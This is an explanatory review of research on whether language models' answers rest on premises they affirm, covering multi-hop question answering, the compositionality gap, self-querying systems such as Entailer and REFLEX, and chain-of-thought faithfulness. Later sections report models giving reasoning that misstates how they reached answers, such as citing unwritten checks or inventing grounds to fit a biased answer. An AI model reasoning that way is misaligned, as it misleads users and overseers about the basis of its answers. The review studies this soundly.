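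| Both | 23.0% | 4.9% |
| Only the first (the bridge entity) | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Only the second | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Total | 58.1% | 41.9% |

DFGN answered the multi-hop question correctly in 58.1% of examples. In 35.1% of all examples, it answered that question correctly but got at least one sub-question wrong, so its unsupported-conclusion rate is 35.1/58.1, or 60.4%. It answered both sub-questions correctly in 27.9% of all examples, and in 4.9% of all examples it did this but answered the multi-hop question incorrectly, so its missed-conclusion rate is 4.9/27.9, or 17.6%.

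A correct answer to a multi-hop question was only modest evidence that DFGN could supply the facts behind it. The model answered both sub-questions correctly in 27.9% of all examples, and in 39.6% of those where it answered the multi-hop question correctly.

Exact matching rejects "1986 to 2013" when the expected answer is "from 1986 to 2013", so Tang and colleagues also tried a looser rule based on F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer from 0 to 1. They accepted an answer if its F1 was above 0.8, or above 0.6 when the given answer contained the expected one or vice versa. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

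| System | Unsupported, exact match | Unsupported, partial match | Missed, exact match | Missed, partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4% | 48.9% | 17.6% | 10.4% |
| DecompRC | 50.4% | 38.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| CogQA | 49.8% | 38.9% | 11.9% | 9.9% |

The looser rule lowers each unsupported rate by 11 or 12 points, so some of the original failures were only differences of wording. But more than a third of the correct final answers still lack a premise. DecompRC's result is perhaps the most surprising, because the model works by splitting questions into simpler ones, and the researchers used its splitting method to draft the sub-questions.

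People would not score perfectly on such a test either. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave annotators 150 multi-step questions with the relevant paragraphs, and they scored 84.3% on average. If someone answered each of two sub-questions correctly at that rate, independently of each other and of the main question, their unsupported-conclusion rate would be 29%. The real figure for people is probably lower, because the sub-questions in HotpotQA are easier than the questions these annotators faced.

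### Answers that bypass the bridge entity

One HotpotQA question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The movie is *End of Days*, and the answer is 1999. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a system answered "1999" both to this question and to a version that named *End of Days*. But when asked which movie stars Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective, it answered *True Lies*, the subject of one of the irrelevant paragraphs.

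The system could have found the year without identifying the film. The paragraph about the Guns N' Roses song "Oh My God" gives 1999 as its release date, so a system that looks for a year close to the band's name will find it. In the failures they examined, Tang and colleagues often found that the words of the second sub-question closely resembled the words around the answer.

DFGN's counts support the same conclusion. It got the multi-hop question right 84% of the time when it answered only the second sub-question correctly, and 82% of the time when it answered both correctly, so naming the bridge entity made no visible difference. The other two systems did better when they answered both correctly, with DecompRC rising from 85% to 91% and CogQA from 75% to 88%.

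Three studies from 2019 had already raised doubts about HotpotQA. As Tang and colleagues recount, Jiang and Bansal added misleading paragraphs to expose systems that relied on shortcuts. Chen and Durrett answered many of the questions with a model that treated sentences separately, and Min and colleagues did much the same with a system built for single-step questions. These experiments showed that many of the questions don't require two steps. The sub-questions test whether a system that answers a question correctly also gets the underlying facts right, which the earlier experiments did not establish.

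Some shortcuts come from how the question is written. *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (2023) gives the example "Watertown International Airport and Blue Grass Airport, are in which country?" The question implies that both airports are in the same country, so looking up either one is enough. A question that asks for a date can also be answered by guessing if the paragraphs contain only one date. To prevent such guesses, Schnitzler and colleagues added another step to existing questions. For example, they changed a question about when the father of Louis XIV was born to ask for the date three weeks later, which does not appear in the text.

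### Models that generate their answers

DFGN and the other two systems select an answer from the text. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, studied two models that write their own answers. UnifiedQA had to answer from memory, while RAG received two passages per sub-question, including one that contained the answer. The researchers trained both models on single-step and multi-hop questions from ComplexWebQuestions.

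When UnifiedQA answered only the second sub-question correctly, it still got the multi-hop question right 46% of the time, compared with 75% for RAG. These percentages are shares of cases with a failed sub-question, whereas unsupported-conclusion rates are shares of correct final answers. If a model rarely failed only the first sub-question, such cases would make up few of its correct answers, even if it usually got the multi-hop question right in them. The missed-conclusion rates, 15% for UnifiedQA and 12% for RAG, are directly comparable with those for HotpotQA.

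In one unsupported conclusion, a model answered that the Indianapolis Colts won the 2006 NFC championship in American football, when the Seattle Seahawks did. Asked for the winning team's stadium, it correctly named the Seahawks' stadium. In one missed conclusion, a model correctly answered that Corona beer comes from Mexico and that Felipe Calderón was Mexico's president in 2011. Asked who was president in 2011 of the country that makes Corona, it named Juan Manuel Santos, the president of Colombia.

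For one type of multi-hop question, in which the answer must satisfy two conditions, the models' accuracy is enough to calculate the minimum share of correct answers that are unsupported. RAG got 66.5% of these questions right but only 25.1% of their first sub-questions. Even if its final answer was right every time it got the first sub-question right, RAG got the first sub-question wrong for at least 62% of its correct final answers.

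This minimum is less damning than it seems. One such question asks which team that won Super Bowl XLIV had Reggie Bush as a player in 2011. The first sub-question asks which teams he was on that year, and Jiang and colleagues accept an answer only if it lists both the Miami Dolphins and the New Orleans Saints. A model that names only the Saints fails the sub-question, although the Saints are the only team it needs for the full question. A model could also answer the full question by naming the Super Bowl winner and ignoring Bush.

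Jiang and colleagues also gave the models the multi-hop question and asked them to name the bridge entity. UnifiedQA's reply matched its answer to the first sub-question only 51% of the time, compared with 80% for RAG. The wording of a question therefore affects which premise a model appears to accept, especially when the model has to rely on memory.

### From GPT-3.5 to Gemma 3

Larger models may remember the answers to questions about Wikipedia because they have trained on its text. In *COFCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4 rewrite Wikipedia passages with invented names and facts, and had people check the rewrites. *Lights Out Paris*, the first album by the American hip-hop artist Sims, became *Brilliant*, by the Australian "Shout" artist Allen. The models had to answer from the passages they were given. These are the rates for 300 two-step questions, scored by exact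 match.

| Model | Multi-hop questions right | Unsupported conclusions | Missed conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 54.1% | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.3% | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Bing Chat | 41.6% | 32.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 38.9% | 61.4% | 37.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 57.1% | 41.2% |

(The published percentages for a sixth model, text-davinci-003, add up to 110%, so the table leaves it out.)

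GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro have unsupported rates close to those of the 2019 systems, while GPT-4 and o1-preview have much lower rates. Wu and colleagues nevertheless stress that GPT-4 reached only "36.3% correct reasoning chains". That percentage is out of all the questions, and GPT-4 answered most of the remaining ones incorrectly. When GPT-4 answered a multi-hop question correctly, it also answered both sub-questions correctly about 82% of the time.

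Exact matching probably makes even these rates too high. Wu and colleagues note that it rejects "4 August 2002" when the expected answer is "2002". They also checked by hand 20 four-step questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, and found that about 4 rested on wrong answers to sub-questions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Under exact matching, GPT-4 got about 40% of the four-step questions right but only 23% of the final sub-questions, so at least two-fifths of its correct answers would count as unsupported, which is near the top of that range.

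In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) reused Tang's sub-questions to test Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2025. They removed every question that the models under test could answer with only one of the two necessary paragraphs, then supplied just those two paragraphs for each remaining question. With everything in English, 12% of Gemma's correct answers were unsupported. The rate rose to 16% when at least one paragraph was in another language, and for questions in Chinese it rose from 20% to 39%. Some of the increase may be a marking problem, because Gemma replied to Chinese questions in the wrong language more often when the paragraphs were not all in Chinese.

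Meng and colleagues then deleted words from the paragraphs and measured how much each deletion lowered the probability of the correct answer. Even when Gemma could not name the bridge entity, the paragraph containing it accounted for at least a third of the combined effect. For English questions, that paragraph usually mattered more when Gemma could not name the entity than when it answered everything correctly. Gemma therefore seems to have used information that it could not report when asked, whereas Tang and colleagues had taken a failed sub-question as a sign that a system skipped a step.

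We found no unsupported-conclusion rate for the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade et al., 2025) examines newer models on multi-hop questions, but it classifies the steps the models write out. A model may leave a step out of its written reasoning and still answer a direct question about it correctly.

### The compositionality gap

The best-known measure, the *compositionality gap*, counts only missed conclusions. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023) defines it as the share of multi-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every sub-question correctly. Other papers sometimes describe the gap as a drop in accuracy from single-step to multi-hop questions, which is a different quantity. For instance, RAG scored slightly higher on multi-hop questions than on first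 sub-questions (60.3% against 58.7%), yet it missed 12% of its conclusions.

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is, because a lucky guess is scored as if the model had correctly drawn the conclusion. In the dataset that Press and colleagues built, a typical question asks for the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched a large public collection of training text for the names in these questions. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. A model trained on such text might link the two directly, without recalling the country.

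Yang and colleagues built a stricter test called SOCRATES, which asks models to complete sentences. One example requires the name of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The models get no passages to read and must answer without first writing down the year. To remove shortcuts, the researchers dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared together anywhere in 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. To exclude guesses, they also gave each model a version that replaced the name, as in "the year the person was born", and discarded its correct answer to the full question if it answered this version correctly too.

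The tests covered 41 models from 2024 or earlier. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew both facts, it combined them successfully only 8.4% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 7.6% of the time. The models' success depended heavily on the bridge entity, which links the two facts.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conclusions, all questions | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 17.4% | 15.5% |
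| Bridge entity is a year | 93.3% | 94.3% |

Years are the bridge entity in 96% of the questions, so the overall rate mostly reflects models' poor performance on those questions. Years are over-represented because the filter removed most questions whose subject and answer appear in the same document, which is common in some other types of question. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because facts about a country often appear together in training text.

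On a similar set of questions without these filters, the models' average success rate was about three times as high. The check for guessing may overcorrect, because it removes only correct answers, including any that the model reached by combining the facts but could also have guessed. The missed-conclusion rates are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

OLMo 7B offers a cleaner test because its training text is public, so the researchers could confirm that the subject and answer never appeared together in it. At some point in its training, the model could state both facts needed for 110 questions that it was unlikely to answer correctly by guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly, and for 12 of those 13 it learned the separate facts first. Some models can therefore combine facts without writing out the steps or relying on a shortcut, but this one rarely did.

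In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested reliably combined two facts when the second step followed the pattern of their training examples. When it did not, the models always failed, even though they had learned the second fact by itself.

Letting GPT-4o write out its reasoning reduced its missed conclusions on SOCRATES from 92.4% to 7.2%. Almost no model failed a question with written reasoning that it had answered correctly without it.

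### When the model reliably knows the facts

A model may answer a question about a fact correctly by luck, so some apparent failures to draw a conclusion could come from facts the model barely knows. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) check for this in *Composition Collapse* with a "double gate". To pass the first gate, a model must answer questions about each fact correctly and consistently across several wordings. To pass the second, it must answer every sub-question correctly on its own. A wrong answer to the full question counts as a failure to combine the facts only if the model has passed both gates.

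Their 390 questions are about the dates of historical events. The simplest ask which of two events came first, while others ask a model to put up to eight events in order or find the one that falls in a given period. Three open-weight models did about equally well on the individual facts, with 87.7% to 89.9% of their answers correct and consistent. Of the two-event cases that passed the check on individual facts, Qwen3-8B failed none, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12%, and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. DeepHermes-3's result comes from only 19 cases and is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two events.

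Failures rise with the number of facts a question depends on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 69.8% of questions in the four-fact group (which includes some with seven facts) and 81.1% in the eight-fact group. Failure rates also vary with the type of question. In the four-fact group, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of questions about which event came after another, but 92.9% of those that asked it to rank all the events.

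Unreliable knowledge explains only a small part of this. When Yu and colleagues removed the first gate, the models' overall failure rates rose by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Marking errors explain rather more. The researchers attributed 70 of the 251 failures they reviewed (28%) to scoring or formatting.

They also gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented facts in the prompt, so it did not have to recall them. It answered all the sub-questions correctly for 36 of 165 questions, but still got most of those 36 questions wrong. The paper reports a failure rate of 88.9%, but its figures for the separate tasks add up to 28 failures, or 78%.

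Training can reduce the problem, though mainly for questions like those in the training set. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two and four facts, using a method that rewards correct answers. The failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while the model's accuracy on individual facts hardly changed. On eight-fact questions, the failure rate fell only from 81.1% to 74.2%. When they instead trained the same model to copy worked examples of reasoning, the failure rate on four-fact questions rose to 76.9%.

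More written reasoning helped with long questions too. The standard prompt allowed up to four sentences of reasoning. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering, its failure rate in the eight-fact group fell from 92% to 23%. The gains were uneven, with failure rates of 4% on ranking questions and 53% on questions about which event came after another.

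## Premises that the model supplies itself

The sub-questions in a multi-hop test are researchers' guesses at how a model might reach an answer, so a model that fails one may have reached the answer another way. Researchers can avoid guessing by asking the model for both an answer and statements that would support it. In separate prompts, they then ask the model whether each statement is true and whether the statements together imply the answer. Asking a model about its own statements in this way is called *self-querying*.

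An inconsistency is harder to excuse when a model rejects a premise it has just offered than when it fails a sub-question written by someone else. But the model's answer may still rest on other grounds, since a model can generate a reason on request without having used it to reach the answer.

### How Entailer builds a proof

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a question-answering system based on this procedure. They trained one language model, T5-11B, to write premises for a given conclusion, score whether a sentence is true, and score whether a set of premises, if true, would imply a conclusion. The system answers a multiple-choice science question as follows.

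1. It turns each answer option into a sentence, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity".
2. It generates up to six sets of premises for that sentence. One set might be "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity".
3. It scores each premise for truth and each inference for validity, from 0 to 1.
4. It discards any set with a score below 0.5 and multiplies the scores in each remaining set. If the two premises scored 0.95 and 0.98 and the inference 0.99, the proof would score 0.92.
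5. It treats each premise in the best set as a new conclusion and looks for premises that support it, down to three levels. It keeps the extra level only if that raises the premise's score.
6. It chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

*Backward chaining* means working from a conclusion back to its premises. It helps most when the model assigns higher confidence to the premises than to the conclusion. For example, Entailer's answer on whether a suit of armor conducts electricity was uncertain, but it assigned high confidence to both premises. A conclusion with a proof score of 0 may still be true, because the score means only that the system found no proof.

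Choosing answers by their proofs made little difference to accuracy. On 500 questions from the dataset OpenBookQA, Entailer got 75.2% right both when it used proofs and when it only scored each answer option for truth. On 557 questions from QuaRTz, it got 75.4% right with proofs and 74.1% without.

Tafjord and colleagues do not report what share of the generated premises Entailer rejected. That figure would be more relevant here, but it would be hard to interpret because the system deliberately samples very varied premises and needs only one good set. The closest published figure comes from a version that chose the answer with the highest confidence, with or without a proof. On OpenBookQA, 16.8% of its answers were not the ones with the best proof, though they may still have had proofs whose premises the model accepted.

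Annotators checked the premises that had passed the filter in 100 explanations of correct answers. They judged about 90% of these premises to be true and were unsure about nearly all the rest. The conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of cases, compared with 34% for explanations by Macaw, the model used in BeliefBank.

Without the filter, the model will generate a proof for almost any statement. To collect examples of bad reasoning, Tafjord and colleagues had an earlier version of the model write proofs for the three wrong options of each of 1,313 questions, and it produced all 3,939. For example, it supported the conclusion that a rabbit has six legs with the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

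The filter also can't remove a false premise that the model accepts. On 51 OpenBookQA questions, Entailer's proof led to a wrong answer although its direct answer was right. A third of these errors came from false premises, such as the claim that plants grow closer together to conserve water. Another fifth came from proofs in which a premise almost repeated the conclusion. Such proofs would easily pass a test for unsupported conclusions, because a model that affirms a sentence will usually affirm a close paraphrase of it.

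### How REFLEX repairs contradictions

Entailer keeps the best proof and ignores any conflicts with the model's other answers. REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues built on the same trained model, tries to resolve those conflicts. It generates premises for each answer option, then premises for those premises, down to five levels. It also adds the negation of each statement and looks for premises that support the negation. The result is a *belief graph*, a network of statements and the rules that connect them, with more than 350 nodes for an average question.

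The model queries itself to label every statement true or false, with a confidence for each label. Most of the rules are implications from premises to a conclusion, and the model scores these too. Other rules require exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true, and exactly one answer option to be true.

A program called a *weighted MaxSAT solver* then finds the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

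$$\text{cost}=\sum_{\text{flipped labels}} c_s+\sum_{\text{broken rules}} c_r$$

Here $c_s$ is the model's confidence in a label and $c_r$ is its confidence in a rule. REFLEX first rescales a label's raw score $c$ to $e^{9(c-1)}$. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, while 0.9 becomes 0.41, so the solver will flip a label with a raw score of 0.9 much more readily than one with 0.99.

Here is a small graph with invented confidences, already rescaled.

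| Statement or rule | Model's label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A dolphin is a mammal | true | 0.9 |
| Mammals breathe air | true | 0.8 |
| A dolphin breathes air | false | 0.3 |
| A dolphin does not breathe air | true | 0.4 |
| The first two statements imply the third | rule | 0.95 |
| Exactly one of the last two statements is true | rule | 1 |

The model has missed a conclusion. The solver can either keep all the labels and break the first rule, or change some labels.

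| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Accept "a dolphin breathes air" but keep its negation | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 |
| Accept "a dolphin breathes air" and reject its negation | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| Reject "mammals breathe air" | 0.8 |
| Reject "a dolphin is a mammal" | 0.9 |

The repair with the lowest penalty, 0.7, gives the right answer. But if the model's confidence in "mammals breathe air" were 0.6, the solver would mark that statement false instead. The labels would then be consistent, but three of the four would be wrong. If the model's confidence in the first rule were 0.5, the solver would leave every label unchanged and REFLEX would discard the rule.

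Suppose the model affirms that a dolphin breathes air and is a mammal, but denies that mammals breathe air. The conclusion is unsupported, but it breaks no rule because the first rule applies only when both premises are true. The penalty is therefore 0, and REFLEX changes nothing. It would make a change only if the conclusion conflicted with something else, such as premises the model accepts for the conclusion's negation.

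### What the repair achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of science questions.

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency here is 1 − τ, so these figures cover only missed conclusions. On EntailmentBank, the model missed 13.0% of the conclusions whose premises it affirmed. With the repaired labels, the rate was 3.9%.

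The gain in consistency is also close to guaranteed, because the solver is designed to avoid the rule violations that the score counts. Accuracy is the more demanding test, and it hardly changed, with about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OpenBookQA and one or two fewer on QuaRTz.

On a development set, consistency rose from 87.5% to 96.1% with all the rules in place, and to 93.8% when the researchers hid from the solver the rules linking premises to conclusions. Most of the improvement could therefore be achieved just by making the model choose between a statement and its negation, and between the answer options.

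Repair can also spread an error. In one example, the model correctly denied that river deltas can always provide fresh water. But it was confident that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to match. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the solver had failed to fix incorrect beliefs. In about another 30%, the graph lacked an important rule, such as that a person with two lungs can survive the loss of one.

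This process makes the surrounding system consistent but leaves the language model unchanged, so the model would still give the same contradictory answers if asked the same questions again. Kassner and colleagues describe the model as frozen, and claim only that the graph shows how the overall system reached its answer, not how the model reasons internally. They suggest using the repaired labels to update the model, but leave that to future work.

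Their claim seems right within its limits, and a user who sees only the final answer may not care which component produced it. But the figures from before the repair are the relevant ones for judging whether the model's own answers are consistent with each other.

### Other ways to combine the answers

*Maieutic Prompting*, by Jung, Qin and colleagues (2022), was a predecessor of REFLEX. The method prompts a model to explain why a statement would be true and why it would be false, then asks for explanations of those explanations. It also uses a MaxSAT solver to settle the conflicts. Kassner and colleagues note that, unlike REFLEX, maieutic prompting does not ask the model whether it accepts the inferences and cannot represent premises that imply a conclusion only when taken together, like those about blackbirds.

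In both methods, a confident answer is hard to overturn even if the model is often confidently wrong. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating the model's confidence as noisy evidence about whether a statement is true. The method, BTProp, starts from a statement the model has written and builds a tree of related claims. It may split the statement into parts, generate premises for or against it, or ask the model for corrected versions. A separate program checks whether each premise or correction supports or contradicts the claim above it.

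To learn how much a confidence score is worth, the researchers compared scores with the truth on labelled statements. The model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 65% of the true statements, but also to 32% of the false ones. If true and false statements are equally common, the probability that such a statement is true is

$$\frac{0.65}{0.65+0.32}\approx 0.67.$$

That is far below 0.9. Scores under 0.2 were no more decisive. The model gave them to 12% of true statements and 30% of false ones, so a statement with such a score still has a 29% chance of being true.

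BTProp combines this evidence across the tree. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a statement, 0.95 to a claim that the statement entails, and 0.1 to a claim that contradicts it. If each claim is equally likely to be true or false when the statement is false, BTProp's probability for the statement rises from 0.29 to 0.43. A second pair of claims with the same scores would raise it to 0.59. BTProp therefore overrides the model's weak denial gradually, whereas a solver would switch the label from false to true as soon as keeping it false carried the larger total penalty.

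Hou and colleagues report that BTProp separates true statements from false ones 3% to 9% better than the best earlier methods on two benchmarks. Like REFLEX, BTProp leaves the model unchanged. It estimates whether a statement is true, and this estimate may differ from the model's own answer.

### Wrong answers that bring false premises with them

Entailer and REFLEX prompt a model for premises because their methods require them, but chatbots often give premises unprompted after an answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied whether models accept the reasons they give for wrong answers. The researchers wrote three sets of yes/no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a given list of flights.

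ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually began with yes or no and then justified the answer. When the answer was wrong, the justification often included a false claim. For example, a model that wrongly said a number was not prime might give two false factors. The researchers asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the number was divisible by one of those factors. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

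They attribute this to the model committing to an answer in its first word, before it has done any working, and then continuing in a way that fits. The error "snowballs" because one mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise have made.

These percentages are shares of the false claims behind wrong answers, whereas unsupported-conclusion rates would also include correct answers. They show that GPT-4 could identify most of the false premises it had used. The model had said in one conversation that a number had a particular factor and denied it in another, which is a contradiction even though a number can be composite without having that factor.

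### Models as judges of their own reasoning

Newer models often write their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can ask them about individual steps. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They looked for correct answers that depended on a plainly illogical step the model never acknowledged.

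In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer n for which $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. It tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, and then ruled out every n from 2 upwards, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that it had not written. The same model, when asked in a new chat whether this step was an obviously invalid deduction, said yes.

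These shortcuts appeared in 13 of Claude's 69 correct answers. They appeared in 5 of 114 when Claude used its "thinking" mode, which produces longer reasoning before the answer, and in 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1, another thinking model. The researchers then had each model judge all the steps in its own correct answers.

| Model | Confirmed shortcuts it called illogical | Other steps it called illogical |
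|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 of 21 | 88 of 1,240 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 6 of 10 | 137 of 3,716 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 50 of 1,408 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 of 4 | 24 of 940 |
| Qwen 72B | 3 of 14 | 10 of 420 |
| QwQ 32B | 0 of 1 | 17 of 485 |

Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. The numbers are very small, but Claude called 81% of its confirmed shortcuts illogical, compared with 7% of its other steps, so its objections were not random. However, most of the steps it called illogical were ones that the researchers had not classed as shortcuts.

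Claude's results are also partly circular, because the thinking version of Claude did the first round of screening and people reviewed only the steps it flagged. The thinking version still called only 6 of its own 10 shortcuts illogical, although one would expect Claude to agree with a list it helped draw up.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proofs are stronger evidence that models can recognise their own faulty steps, because a program identified those steps. But formal steps are easier to judge than gaps in a written argument, so the weaker models' failures on the Putnam problems do not conflict with this evidence.

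### Agreement between generator and evaluator

A broader type of test asks models to follow a writing instruction and then judge whether they succeeded. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the four tests that concern arguments, the model answers a question with reasoning of a specified quality and later judges its reply, seeing the question but not the instruction. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores, which correct for chance.

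| What the model had to write | How often it later judged that it had done so |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct reasoning | 83% |
| Correct answer, wrong reasoning | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% |
| Correct answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% |

On average, the models rejected about 17% of the arguments that they had tried to get right. The rate ranged from 8% for GPT-4o to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a wide margin of error for each model. The evaluator judges the answer and the reasoning together, so it is unclear whether a rejection was due to a premise, the inference or the answer.

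The last row does not by itself show that models overlook missing premises, because a model also fails this test if it ignores the instruction and writes a complete argument. It can also be hard to say which arguments are incomplete. In the prompt's own example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the argument is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this incomplete because it does not rule out other divisors of 11, but it eliminates the other three options, which is enough to answer the question.

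In all four tests, the evaluator agrees with the generator by answering "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would therefore have perfect agreement, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to answer "yes".

The habit might help explain the researchers' most surprising result, that models which agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed (p = 0.036). Within a single model, higher agreement on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it (p = 0.66). The relation across models also became much weaker when the researchers left out the test of incomplete reasoning. They compare that test to a model endorsing advice that omits safety warnings, but the comparison does not match the scoring, which counts a model as consistent when it says that its reasoning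 *is* incomplete. Because the study covered only ten models, the safest conclusion is that self-agreement does not guarantee reliability.

### Whether it helps to write the premises first

Premises that a model writes can influence its answer only if it writes them before the answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their errors, although some remained. Entailer goes further and accepts only answers with premises the model affirms. This removes unsupported conclusions from its chosen proofs almost by definition, but it did not make Entailer noticeably more accurate.

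A model may already lean towards an answer before it writes any reasoning, so putting the reasoning first does not show that it led to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues tested for such leanings with 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. The models answered each question ten times, reasoning before each answer. The researchers flagged a pair if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question.

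Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, usually said that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one reply, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked instead whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

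The share of pairs flagged ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short period of thinking. In many flagged pairs, the model changed the facts as well as the answer, for example by giving the same film two release dates. The model would give at most one of those dates if asked directly, so at least one of the answers rests on a premise that the model would not affirm.

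The wording of a question might affect which date a model recalls, and the model could then reason from a wrong date to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not established whether the premise or the answer comes first. But they note that among the eight models with the most flagged pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs showed a change of argument without any change of facts. Faulty recall can't explain these pairs, though the figure is rough because the automatic labels for changes of argument agreed poorly with human ones.

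These studies do not test whether writing premises first reduces unsupported conclusions. That would require asking a model the same questions with and without prior reasoning, and then asking separately about each premise. But one result suggests that more reasoning can also lead a model to produce more premises to fit a conclusion. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think for only about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it declined to answer at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the number of flagged pairs rose slightly. In about 80% of those pairs, the model had declined to answer at least once under the lower limit, but with longer reasoning it often invented grounds for a yes or a no.

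## Statements linked by rules that researchers supply

Researchers can fix the premises, the conclusion and the rule that connects them in advance, then ask every model the same questions. When models write their own premises, each model is tested on different ones. One may support "a suit of armor conducts electricity" with a fact about metal and another with a fact about lightning, so a difference in their scores may reflect only the choice of premises. Fixing the statements also lets researchers include false ones to detect models that answer yes to everything, and know beforehand which combinations of answers would be inconsistent.

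Supplying the rules gives researchers this control but limits them to a narrow range of subjects. A rule is only worth writing if it applies to many cases, and such rules are easiest to find in taxonomy, where what is true of dogs is usually true of poodles. A model's answers about whether poodles have tails may be a poor guide to how it handles arguments on other subjects.

### Rules about animals and plants

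To build BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues chose 121 common concepts, such as "mammal", from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. They rewrote selected entries as rules, so the entry that dogs have tails became "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". To find concepts that exclude each other, they used the category hierarchies in ConceptNet and in WordNet, a dictionary database, and assumed that nothing belongs to two neighbouring branches. They collected 1,836 implications and 388 exclusions. Each exclusion counts as two rules, one for each direction, so the total is 2,612 rules.

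Replacing X with 85 kinds of animal and plant produced 12,525 statements. Annotators labelled only the statements that no other statement implied, and a program applied the rules to label the rest.

When a solver corrected Macaw's answers on BeliefBank, the share of applicable rules they satisfied rose from about 72% to about 95%. Their F1, which combines the share of true statements the model affirms with the share of its affirmations that are true, rose from 69% to 86%. REFLEX used a similar solver on science questions, and accuracy hardly changed. One reason for the difference is that the rules used to correct the BeliefBank answers had also produced many of the labels, so answers that satisfied the rules tended to match the labels.

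Another reason is that Macaw answered yes to many false statements, which left the exclusion rules plenty to correct. For example, it answered yes to both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". The solver changed the second answer to no, because changing the first would have broken other rules. But the solver also changed the correct answer "a rat is not a cat" to "a rat is a cat", because rats have tails and catch mice.

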